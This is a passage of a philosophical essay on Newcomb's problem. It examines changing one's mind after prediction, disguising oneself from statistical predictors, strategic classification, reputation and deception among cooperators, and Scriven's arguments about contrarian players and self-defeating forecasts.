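Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that the idea of deciding one way and then switching rests on a misunderstanding of what a decision is. They see a decision as a process that runs from the interview with the predictor to the final choice, and they compare it to a golf swing. Golf instructors insist on a good follow-through. It can't affect the ball's flight, since the ball has already gone, but a golfer who isn't going to complete it swings differently before she hits the ball. Viger, Hoefer and Viger imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who reasons that any effort after impact can only hurt her. She plans to stop swinging as soon as the ball has left, and she hits one bad shot after another.

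Viger and colleagues also describe a player who convinces herself that she will take one box. In the second room, she reasons that if she fooled herself, she must also have fooled Cassandra, their game-show oracle, so she takes both boxes. They think that this strategy would leave signs as well, and that Cassandra would still be right 99% of the time if everyone used it. The player's expected winnings would then be $11,000, compared with $990,000 for an honest one-boxer.

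The 99% figure is stipulated in the problem, so it doesn't explain how Cassandra would recognise these players. Viger and colleagues give a further reason to think she could. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices mostly fit together over time, and that Cassandra's forecast depends on the same psychological make-up that later produces the choice. They contrast this with a contestant who falls ill after the interview and sends a friend in her place. Cassandra has never examined the friend, so they agree that the friend should take both boxes. A player who changes her mind gets a similar advantage only if the change makes her as unfamiliar to Cassandra as the friend is.

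Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. He directs the objection at Viger and colleagues and at the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that a player decides at the time of the interview, even if she has never thought about the question. On Spohn's view, later reflection often just reveals what the player had already decided. Spohn admits that this sounds strange, and Neal's objection is a serious one for him. It is less serious for Viger and colleagues, who accept that a player may change her mind several times after the interview but claim that Cassandra can foresee the player's final decision.

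The golf comparison is convincing for planned switches but not for all changes of mind. A golfer who plans to stop her swing early spoils her shot, but a golfer who gets a cramp just after impact does not. Similarly, once in the second room, a player might come across an argument for two-boxing that is new to her, and she may have shown no sign of this in the examination room. Even a predictor that allows for such arguments would probably miss some of these players, who would get $1,001,000. Their method wouldn't help anyone who set out to follow it, because that player would be planning to switch.

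### A duel with a brain-reading machine

There is some experimental evidence about backing out of an act after a machine has predicted it. A slow electrical signal called the readiness potential starts building up over the brain's movement areas more than a second before a spontaneous movement. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, used this signal in what they called a duel between people and a computer. Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes the same experiment in detail.

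The researchers recruited twelve people and, after the first stage, dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect reliably. Each participant sat with one foot near a pedal and watched a light. After the light turned green, they had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the light turned red. Pressing on green won a point, and pressing after it turned red lost one.

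In stage I, the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers then trained a program on each participant's brain recordings from that stage. In stages II and III, the program turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. The participants didn't know about this change in stage II. Before stage III, the researchers told them that the computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable. The percentages of trials that ended in each way were:

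| Outcome | Stage I: random | Stage II: predicting, players unaware | Stage III: predicting, players warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed on green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move after red, but stopped before pressing | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light, no visible movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Warning the participants made no significant difference to how often they pressed without being caught, and their readiness potentials looked the same as before. But they could still cancel a movement after the signal had begun. If the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle became active, they hardly ever moved. If it turned red later, they usually couldn't help starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the pedal. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review that includes the experiment,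 notes that the point of no return probably varies from one trial to the next.

Trials with a red light and no movement are hard to interpret, since the program might have raised a false alarm. Schultze-Kraft looked for a second brain signal that accompanies preparation for movement. A program trained to recognise it classified these trials with 58.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that people had been preparing to press in at least some of these trials and changed their minds in time.

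The computer was not a very strong opponent. Although an early conference abstract by the same group, *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (2014), reported that participants "consistently lost the duel", even the warned participants in the later experiment won points in 30.8% of trials and lost them in only 22.8%. In most of the trials where they pressed after red, the leg muscle was already active when the light changed, so the program was detecting a movement that had begun. Schultze-Kraft attributes many of the undetected presses to cautious settings meant to avoid false alarms, not to skill at evasion.

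These results bear on Slezak's suggestion that a readiness potential could provide a "precise, reliable prediction" in a laboratory version of Newcomb's problem. A program trained on each person's brain activity still missed nearly a third of the trials, and people could often cancel the movement even when the program detected the signal early. Someone who paid out a million dollars as soon as the signal appeared would therefore sometimes pay for an act the person never performed.

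But the participants cancelled in response to a red light, and players in Newcomb's problem get no such signal. The researchers had also told them that the computer based its predictions on their previous actions, so they had not been asked to disguise their brain activity. They made only about a hundred more movements each after the warning, and Schultze-Kraft allows that longer practice might have helped. In the later paper *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) gave people feedback on their readiness potentials and found no evidence that they could suppress the signal and still move.

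The participants also had nothing to think over. They chose when to press a pedal, not which of two things to do, and they had no reason to prefer one moment to another. A player in the second room has plenty of time, and if she changes her mind, it will probably be because a different argument convinced her. We can't learn from an experiment on the last second before a foot movement how often that happens, or whether a predictor who examined her an hour earlier would have expected it.

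## Passing for another kind of player

A predictor that relies on outward signs, such as a player's age, education or record in other games, doesn't consider her intentions, so she gains nothing by faking them. But she may be able to show the same signs as people who usually take one box.

Neal's example of a predictor with 77% accuracy makes it possible to work out what that is worth. Call the group that contains 80% of people, few of whom take one box, group 1, and the other, just over half of whom do, group 2. Since the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in group 2 but for only 13.9% of group 1, a player's expected payoff depends on which group she appears to belong to:

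| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like group 1 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Looks like group 2 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

For a two-boxer from group 1, passing for group 2 is worth $861,000, far more than the $1,000 in the second box. A one-boxer from group 1 would gain just as much, and in her case the disguise would correct the forecast. Without it, she expects only $139,000, although she does exactly what the predictor means to reward.

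A player who knew all these figures would not be facing a genuine Newcomb problem, because she would learn nothing more about the opaque box from her choice. But few players would know this much. The predictor can keep its groups secret, or base them on things people rarely know about themselves, such as brain volume or gene variants. It can also combine many signs. Twenty yes-or-no signs produce over a million combinations, and Neal estimates that the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to count how often each combination goes with one-boxing. He suggests fitting a simpler statistical model and grouping people by their predicted probability of one-boxing. To pass for a likely one-boxer, a player would have to know roughly how the model weights the twenty signs, and then change enough of them.

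The best group to join can be one where most people take both boxes. In another of Neal's examples, 90% of people belong to a group that always takes both boxes, and 10% belong to a group where two in five take one box and the rest take both. The predictor achieves 94% accuracy by predicting two-boxing for everyone in the large group and one-boxing for 94% of the small group. The two-boxers in the small group expect about $942,000 each without deceiving anyone. A member of the large group who passed for one of them would expect the same, instead of $1,000.

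### When the disguise spreads

Suppose some members of group 1 in the first example, one-boxers and two-boxers alike, learn to pass for members of group 2. If one in ten members of group 1 do this and the predictor doesn't change its method, it will predict 69% of two-boxers correctly instead of 77%. If all members of group 1 do it, the predictor will be wrong about every two-boxer.

A more careful predictor would notice that group 2 had grown and that its apparent members now took one box less often. It could then adjust its forecasts. The table shows the best it could do while remaining equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers:

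| Share of group 1 in disguise | One-box forecasts for those who look like group 1 | One-box forecasts for those who look like group 2 | Accuracy | Two-boxer's payoff, undisguised | Two-boxer's payoff, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 100% | 77% | $140,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 10% | 4.3% | 100% | 77% | $44,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 50% | 0% | 70% | 61% | $1,000 | $705,000 |
| All | – | 50% | 50% | – | $501,000 |

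About 14% of group 1 can adopt the disguise without reducing the predictor's accuracy. The predictor was already forecasting one-boxing for that many of them at random, so it can compensate by giving fewer such forecasts to the rest. This hurts the undisguised members of group 1, who lose their chance of a lucky forecast. Beyond 14%, accuracy falls, and when everyone looks alike the predictor can only guess.

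The disguise becomes less valuable as it spreads, but it is still worth about $500,000 when almost everyone in group 1 has adopted it, because the predictor forecasts two-boxing for anyone who still looks like group 1. If the disguise is cheap, people have reason to keep adopting it until the sign is useless.

### Signs that are expensive to fake

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own a lot of books. A school could use this to choose its pupils, but parents who found out could buy many books and leave them unread.

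In their model, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" then decides whether to change what the Jury will see. The Contestant scores 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, with a deduction for making the change, so faking is worthwhile only if the deduction is less than 2. The Jury wants to judge people by what they were like before they changed anything.

In simple cases, the Jury can do this by raising the bar. Suppose a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and parents would buy up to 40 extra books to get a place. If the school asks for 100 books, families with only 70 will buy the other 30. If it asks for 140, only families that already had at least 100 will find it worthwhile to reach that number. The school gets the pupils it wanted, but a family with 110 books now has to buy 30 more that it may never read.

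This remedy would be hard to use in Newcomb's problem because the prize is so large. In Neal's example, a player from group 1 would pay up to $861,000 to look like group 2. The predictor would do better to look for signs that people can't change, such as where they were born, and to check them against records.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that some features are harder for a spammer to change than others. Lengthening a message is easy, for example, but removing the link it was meant to advertise defeats its purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little faking and they had somewhat misjudged how hard the features were to change. But the faking was simulated, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would have responded.

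Later results are less encouraging for prediction. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as faking increases, even with the method of Hardt and colleagues. A predictor that learns as it goes can do much worse. One standard method keeps every rule that fits past cases and predicts whatever most of those rules predict. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) proves that this method can be wrong every time when people adapt to its current rule, even if a perfect rule exists. One person's faking can also affect other people, as it does the undisguised members of group 1. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) show that a predictor can still learn a good rule in such cases under certain assumptions.

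### Learning from people who respond to the forecast

A predictor can try to solve the problem by updating its rule whenever people change their behaviour. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) examine when this works. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A rule is performatively stable if it is still the best fit for people's behaviour after they have responded to it. The paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable rule that is also close to the best available.

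But a stable rule can be useless. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin for everyone who looks like group 2 and forecasts two-boxing for anyone who looks like group 1. Everyone in group 1 then has good reason to keep looking like group 2. As long as they do, the predictor can't tell the groups apart, and it can't improve on the coin without becoming more accurate about one kind of player than the other. Its rule fits the behaviour the rule produces, but its forecasts are right only half the time.

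*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a wide range of learning methods end up at stable rules, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes a case where methods that look for a stable rule arrive at the worst one possible. A predictor facing imitators may therefore have to do more than keep learning from its mistakes. It may have to replace a sign that currently seems informative with one that is harder to copy.

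Players can't fake a sign if they don't yet know that anyone will use it. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment with a fictitious computer program, participants answered questions, mostly in games played for points, before they learned that their answers had any bearing on a Newcomb problem. The first box held 20 points and the second might hold 250. The researchers claimed that 92% of those who took only the second box found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. On those figures, one-boxers could expect 230 points and two-boxers about 62.

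Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box and 35% took both. The rule that Shafir and Tversky later fitted to the earlier answers might have worked less well if the participants had known in advance that those answers mattered. But answering differently could have lost them points in the earlier games. Neal also points out that the stakes were only about a dollar and that the session had dozens of questions and took around 40 minutes. People may not have bothered to think about how to beat the program.

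### Being known as a cooperator

Most of the earlier questions in that experiment were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other. If they can read each other's characters, each is a predictor as well as a player. A person with a reputation for cooperating may find partners who will cooperate with her, and someone who only looks like a cooperator can exploit such partners.

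David Gauthier, who thought it rational to drink the toxin, used this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that it is rational to become a "constrained maximiser", a person who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. He accepted that nobody's character is completely transparent, but his argument requires only that people be "translucent", meaning that others can judge them better than by guessing.

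How much better depends on the payoffs. In Gauthier's example, a player gets 1 for betraying a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being betrayed. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and suppose everyone else always defects. Let m be the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and e the probability that a defector fools a conditional cooperator and exploits her. In all other cases, both players defect and get 1/3.

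A conditional cooperator gains 1/3 when she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when a defector fools her. Her expected payoff is

1/3 + r × m × 1/3 − (1 − r) × e × 1/3.

A defector gains 2/3 whenever he fools a cooperator, so his expected payoff is

1/3 + r × e × 2/3.

Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3 shows that the cooperator does better if

r × m − (1 − r) × e > 2 × r × e,

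which simplifies to

m / e > (r + 1) / r.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation, and if only a tenth are, more than eleven times as likely. Even when almost everyone is a conditional cooperator, it has to be more than twice as likely.

Disguise is much easier to profit from here than in Newcomb's problem. If half the population are conditional cooperators who recognise each other 80% of the time, a defector needs to fool them only 27% of the time to do better than they do. A two-boxer who conceals his intention would have to fool a predictor with 80% accuracy 79.9% of the time to do better than an honest one-boxer. The main reason is that the defector loses less when he fails. If others see through him, he still gets half the payoff of mutual cooperation, whereas a two-boxer whom the predictor sees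 through gets a thousandth of what a successful one-boxer wins.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds a case this calculation omits, in which one cooperator trusts another who mistakes her for a defector and accidentally exploits her. But his main criticism is that Gauthier's argument may show only how a single rational person should behave on entering a population that simply follows rules. This is a serious problem because, if the others are rational too, they will also be choosing what to become and how to appear, so neither r nor e will stay fixed while the newcomer decides.

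Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, complains that Gauthier does not explain how people come to internalise the disposition of a constrained maximiser. Without an explanation, we can't rule out that a person might sincerely decide to become a cooperator and still defect when the time came, just as someone might resolve at midnight to drink the toxin and then not drink it.

The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that dispositions are not transparent. Even if a person could choose to be a cooperator, he argued, others might not see it, or might not be able to tell her from someone who had only learned to act like one. Gauthier can reply that he never assumed full transparency. But he still needs people to be translucent enough to satisfy the inequality, and he can't just assume that they are when defectors profit from becoming harder to read.

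### Blushes and mimics

Character would be easier to read if it produced signs that people couldn't control. The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions produce such signs. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) observes that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is an advantage when other people need to trust you. He was interested in situations where people benefit from binding themselves to do something that will later seem unattractive. A conscience could bind them, and a blush would show that they had one.

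An imperfect sign is enough in Frank's model, as long as people with a conscience show it more strongly on average than people without one. But if mimics could copy it exactly and at no cost, it would be as useless as group 2's sign becomes once everyone has adopted it. Cooperators would then trust mimics and lose money to them.

Checking for mimics takes effort, so how carefully people check depends on how common mimics are. Suppose that, with Gauthier's payoffs, a cooperator can give up 0.05 to find out for certain what her partner is like. If she trusts everyone, each defector she meets leaves her 1/3 worse off than if she had defected too. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if more than 15% of people are defectors. Below that level, cooperators stop checking and mimics can prosper until they are common enough to make checking worthwhile again. Similarly, Frank argued in 1988 that evolution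 would favour closer scrutiny where being cheated does more harm. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* makes a parallel argument about deception, that more effort should go into it where the gains from cheating are larger. The result could be an arms race in which both abilities improve and neither gains an advantage over the other.

The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson warned that theories like Frank's cannot assume mimicry is impossible, since both animals and people do it. They thought that preferences, the signs of those preferences and reactions to the signs should all evolve in the same model. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, take a step in this direction by letting the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences.

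In the model, each person has a set of preferences and a level of cleverness, and being cleverer carries a penalty. When two people meet, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. If the deception works, the deceiver sees the other person's preferences and can make them believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If it fails, each sees the other's preferences and plays the best response to the other. More successful types become more common over time. A population is stable if a small group of newcomers of any type would do no better than the people already there.

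Heller and Mohlin show that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays to maximise the players' combined payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with Gauthier's payoffs, that means cooperating. Whether such a population is stable depends on how well a clever newcomer would do in it. Suppose being clever enough to deceive people with probability d lowers a player's payoff by k. A newcomer who defects after each successful deception gains 1 − 2/3, or 1/3, each time. He does better than the cooperators if d × 1/3 is greater than k, that is, if the gain of 1/3 is greater than k / d. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of k / d, over all levels of cleverness, the effective cost of deception.

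If the ability to deceive people half the time costs 0.2, and no other level of skill has a lower ratio of cost to success rate, the effective cost is 0.4. Cooperation is then stable, because 0.4 is more than 1/3. If the same ability costs only 0.1, the effective cost is 0.2 and deceivers can invade. They don't necessarily take over, since a population of deceivers isn't stable either. In a population where cooperation is stable, nobody has any skill at deception, because everyone already cooperates and the skill would have a cost and no benefit.

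This depends heavily on what happens when deception fails. Heller and Mohlin assume that people then see each other's preferences perfectly, which lets cooperators recognise and punish defectors. When deception succeeds, they assume that the victim will believe a story even if nobody in the population has ever behaved as it claims. They defend this second assumption by pointing out that different deceivers tell different stories, so no victim collects enough similar cases to learn from.

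That defence wouldn't apply to Newcomb's predictor, who has a record of many players and can check what people with similar stories went on to do. Ordinary people lack such records, but they can partly make up for this by sharing what they know. Ribbonfarm's blog series *Predictable Identities* describes social life as a kind of Newcomb's problem in which people share information about one another's reputations. A deceiver has to keep two accounts of their intentions straight while a whole group tries to work out which is true. Hiding one's character altogether doesn't help much, because people tend not to make generous offers to someone they can't read. A job candidate who never lets the employer get to know them may not get the offer they hoped to exploit.

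### How well people read each other

Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise cooperators. In their 1993 experiment, strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would play a prisoner's dilemma for money afterwards. Each person then chose privately whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what each would do.

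About 74% of the choices were cooperative. When players expected a partner to cooperate, the partner did so about 81% of the time. When they expected a partner to defect, they were right about 57% of the time, although only 26% of all choices were defections. Their predictions were clearly better than guessing, but the percentages imply that they correctly predicted about 89% of the cooperative choices and only about 40% of the defections.

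Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) note that much of the evidence for accurate social judgement comes from situations where people had little incentive to deceive. The 1993 experiment avoids this weakness because everyone knew about the game during the conversation, so a player who planned to defect had a reason to seem friendly. Sparks and colleagues report three further studies that replicate it.

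Other experiments have found less accurate predictions. Students who chatted before learning about the game could not reliably tell who would defect. Players who know about the game have a reason to hide their intentions, but they may be easier to read because they can discuss the game and make promises, and how they do this reveals more than small talk. If so, people in the 1993 experiment may have been judging what their partners were willing to promise, and not just an involuntary sign like a blush.

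Even the more favourable result falls short of what Gauthier needs. If players judge each other independently, two cooperators would recognise each other about 79% of the time, while a defector would pass for a cooperator about 60% of the time. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1.3, but with Gauthier's example payoffs it has to be above two even in a population almost entirely of cooperators. At this level of skill, disguised defectors would do better than conditional cooperators.

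In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with the same level of skill would make honesty more profitable than deception. If the predictor correctly forecast 89% of one-boxers and mistook 60% of two-boxers for one-boxers, the one-boxers would receive an average of $890,000 and the two-boxers $601,000.

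## Finding out the forecast and doing the opposite

A contrarian player, who wants to make the forecast false whatever it is, has to know it before she chooses.

### Two transparent boxes

The easiest way to let the player know the forecast is to make both boxes transparent, as in the version Neal mentions. She takes both boxes if she sees the million in the second, and only the second if it is empty, so neither forecast can be correct.

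Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write such situations as equations. Let P be the forecast and A the player's action. A correct forecast requires P = A, but a player who always does the opposite of the forecast follows the rule A = not-P. Together, these give P = not-P, which has no solution. A player who always does what the forecast says follows the rule A = P, which gives P = P, so either forecast will be correct.

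A player who defies the forecast gets nothing when the second box is empty. She might accept this out of spite, or because she hopes that her resolve will affect how the predictor fills the box. Its effect depends on what the predictor does when neither forecast can be right. If the predictor leaves the box empty, she gets nothing. If it fills the box with probability q, she expects q × $1,001,000. This is more than the $1,000 that a correctly predicted two-boxer gets if q is above about 0.1%, but it is more than the $1,000,000 that a correctly predicted one-boxer gets only if q is above 99.9%.

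Closing the second box removes the difficulty. The player can't base her choice on contents she can't see, so she will make the same choice whatever the forecast was, and one of the two possible forecasts is correct.

Even with transparent boxes, the predictor can know what a contrarian will do, as long as it doesn't act on that knowledge. Suppose it leaves the box empty whenever it can't find a correct forecast. It can then work out that she will see the empty box and take only that one. But if it fills the box because it now expects one-boxing, she will take both boxes. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a predictor in this position as having a correct prediction that it cannot reveal without making it false.

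### Working out a hidden forecast

People often learn of forecasts that nobody has announced. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and proves the agent wrong.

Scriven argues that a player may not need even this much of a hint. If she knows what the predictor knows about her, she can copy its reasoning, reach the same forecast and do something else. His argument, applied to a choice between one box and two, runs as follows:

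1. The player cares more about making the forecast wrong than about which boxes she takes.
2. She knows all the information the predictor uses, and has time to work out everything it implies about her choice.
3. Suppose the information implies that she will take one box. The predictor will forecast that, but she will work it out too and take both.
4. Suppose it implies that she will take both. She will work that out and take one.
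5. So the information implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all.

Scriven thinks this is a more serious limit than the familiar fact that announcing a forecast can spoil it. A predictor can avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help if the forecast can't be made. As Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Someone watching both the player and the predictor could apparently predict the player by expecting the opposite of the predictor's forecast. Scriven accepts this unless the player also wants to defeat the onlooker and knows what the onlooker knows. Even then, she can't defeat two people who make opposite forecasts about a choice between two options. In general, a player with n options can be sure of defeating at most n − 1 predictors.

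The second premise is hard to satisfy. If the predictor has information that the player doesn't know about, she may copy the wrong reasoning and do exactly what it expects. Scriven advises a predictor with such information to save it for an occasion when a lot is at stake, because using it may reveal it to the player. A player can also fail by overestimating the predictor. She might work out that a sophisticated predictor would expect her to take one box, and so take both, when the actual predictor was too crude to expect anything but two-boxing.

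The first premise doesn't fit Newcomb's problem if the player only wants money. Under Scriven's general definition, a contrarian must prefer even the worst outcome of defying a forecast to the best outcome of fulfilling one. In Newcomb's problem, those outcomes are $0 and $1,000,000. A player who worked out the forecast and wanted as much money as possible would take both boxes whatever it was, so two-boxing would be the correct forecast. Poker, which Scriven also mentions, fits better. If a player works out that her opponent expects a bluff, she gains by betting only when she has a strong hand.

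Scriven anticipates the objection that nobody could defy a predictor who knew everything about them. He proposes a test in which someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. If he defies ten guesses in a row, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. This is a good reason to think that people can defy an announced forecast, however well informed. But he hears each guess before he moves, so the test never requires him to find out a hidden forecast.

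### Which of them finishes first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument fails because of the calculation it requires. To forecast the player's choice, the predictor has to follow her reasoning to the end, including her attempt to copy the predictor's calculation. The more she can calculate, the more the predictor has to calculate, which in turn gives her more to copy.

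Suppose, for simplicity, that following somebody else's calculation to the end always takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. Then the result depends on who can do more steps before time runs out:

| Predictor's steps | Player's steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1,000 | The predictor finishes. The player runs out of time before she knows the forecast, and the predictor has foreseen what she then does. |
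| 1,001 | 1,002 | The predictor can't finish and has to guess. The player can copy its whole calculation, including the guess, and defy it. |
| 1,003 | 1,002 | The predictor finishes and the player doesn't, so the forecast is right again. |

Scriven's argument works only if both the predictor and the player finish their calculations. But each needs more steps than the other has, so they can't both have enough. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that it was too slow for this player. If the player runs out of time, she can't defy the forecast because she doesn't know it.

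Lewis and Richardson think the assumption is easy to miss because the sentence "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. There could be a predictor with enough time to forecast any given player's choice, and a player with enough time to escape any given predictor, without there being any pair who both have enough time against each other. Wolpert and Benford cite a related proof that every prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task, which likewise doesn't imply that every algorithm fails on the same task.

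Lewis and Richardson also consider two ways around the problem. First, the predictor might work out a forecast and then reverse it, knowing that the player will do the opposite. This doesn't help, because however many times the predictor reverses itself, it has to stop at some final forecast, and a player with enough time will copy that one. Second, the player might have no time limit, so that she could always outlast the predictor. But if a player can have unlimited time, so can a predictor. If either ever finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the rejected assumption would be true after all. So neither would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson deny that an endless calculation is possible even in principle.

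Rummens and Cuypers object that talk of a race hides the real difficulty. If the predictor has to commit itself at a fixed time and the player then learns the forecast, she can do the opposite without calculating anything, however fast the predictor is. They are right about announced forecasts and transparent boxes, but Lewis and Richardson were answering a claim about forecasts that the player has to work out for herself.

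In the standard Newcomb problem, the player has the advantage that she can keep thinking after the predictor has finished. But to work out the prediction, she would need the predictor's method and data, perhaps including a scan of her own brain, and she has neither and can only calculate by hand.

### A forecast that is part of the world

A device without a mind can defy a forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes one that anyone with a little skill in electronics could build. It is a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other.

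The box becomes puzzling if the world is deterministic, meaning that its complete state at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and all the forces acting on them, and could calculate the entire future. If this intelligence had to feed its prediction into the box, the prediction would be wrong, even though determinism seems to guarantee that it could calculate the right one.

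Ismael answers that determinism implies that the state of the whole universe fixes the future, but not that anyone inside the universe could collect all that information in time to use it. In Newtonian physics, a list of particles and forces is enough to predict the future only if it is complete, since one more particle somewhere could change the result. Someone inside the universe could keep adding to the list forever without establishing that nothing was missing.

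In special relativity, a predictor can't have received all the information that might affect the event it predicts. Suppose it makes its forecast at noon and the box responds one second later. A flash half a second before noon, 200,000 kilometres away, can still affect the box, because its light arrives about a sixth of a second after noon. But no signal from the flash can reach the predictor before it makes the forecast. The same is true, over longer or shorter distances, for any interval between a forecast and the event.

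The other part of Ismael's answer is that the forecast is itself one of the causes of what the box does. To predict the light, the predictor has to know what will go into the box, which is its own prediction. Once it settles on "red", it can work out that "green" would have been right, but if it switches to "green", the answer becomes red. A bystander who knows which prediction is going in can predict the light without this difficulty. Ismael calls this an interference effect. It matters a great deal in forecasting elections or share prices, because people react to what others expect, but hardly at all in forecasting the tides.

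Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between the predictor and the bystander by imagining an observer outside the universe. In a deterministic world, the past fixes both what the predictor writes down and what the player later does. Requiring the two to match adds a condition that the world may not satisfy. The outside observer can always forecast the player's action correctly, because the past doesn't fix that forecast.

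They use this distinction to criticise Scriven's conclusion. He held that the available information must imply either a false forecast or none. But if that information includes the fact that this predictor writes "one box" whenever it is stumped, it implies that a contrarian will take both. The predictor can know this, but it can't write it down and still be right. On their account, the player's behaviour is still determined, but there is a limit to what a predictor who interacts with her can correctly announce.

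In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst is not satisfied with the part of Ismael's answer that depends on missing information. A predictor in a Newtonian universe could collect many facts and simply hope that the list is complete. If the list was complete and the predictor applied the laws correctly, its prediction should be correct, yet the box would still falsify it. Explaining why the predictor can't know enough therefore doesn't explain why it can't succeed by luck.

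Dorst's own solution is to treat the laws of nature as summaries of everything that ever happens, including the future, instead of as rules that already exist and make things happen. Those events include the box falsifying the prediction, so the predictor must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst admits that this solution requires future events not to be settled yet, which is an unusual view to combine with this account of laws.

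That seems a lot to accept just to explain why a box with two lights can't be given a correct forecast. His objection is fair against Ismael's point about missing information, but weaker against her point about interference. Dorst himself allows that the situation may be logically impossible and that there may be nothing more to explain. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the puzzle has any implications for determinism. Whichever side is right about why the forecast fails, a contrarian who learns the forecast can still defeat it.

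### Announced forecasts that come true

If people react to a forecast but don't always do the opposite of what it predicts, the forecaster may be able to account for their reaction. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still be exactly right under certain conditions.

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some voters like to support the underdog, so the candidate loses a quarter of a percentage point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster announces 60%, the candidate loses 2.5 points and gets 57.5%. If the pollster announces 58%, the loss is 2 points and the candidate gets exactly 58%. To find this number, let x be the forecast and solve

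x = 60 − 0.25 × (x − 50),

which gives x = 58. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point, because putting it into the rule gives the same value back.

At least one fixed point always exists if the vote varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps. If the pollster announces 0%, the actual vote can't be lower than the forecast, and if they announce 100%, it can't be higher. At some forecast from 0% to 100%, the forecast and the vote must therefore be equal.

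Scriven replies that real voters may react suddenly. An underdog effect could begin as soon as a candidate appears to be winning. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but 4% of all voters will desert if the forecast puts the candidate above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 48%, and any other forecast produces 52%, so no announced figure is correct. If only 1% would desert, the pollster could announce 51% and be right.

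He also points out that the pollster succeeds only by knowing two things the voters don't, namely how they would have voted without the poll and how they will react to it. A single voter with enough money to repeat the research could use the results to spoil an exact forecast.

A strict contrarian in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem escapes accurate prediction for the same reason as the voters who desert suddenly. Suppose the predictor announces a probability that she will take one box, instead of a yes or no. She is certain to take both boxes if the figure is 50% or more, and one box if it is lower. Her actual probability of one-boxing therefore jumps from 100% to 0% when the announced figure reaches 50%, and the two are never equal.

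Scriven suggests that a player can defeat a forecast that she will do something r% of the time by doing it (100 − r)% of the time. This works for every forecast except 50%, which will be right because she will respond by doing it 50% of the time. However, a 50% forecast isn't much help in deciding whether to fill a box.

### When computing the forecast makes the player poorer

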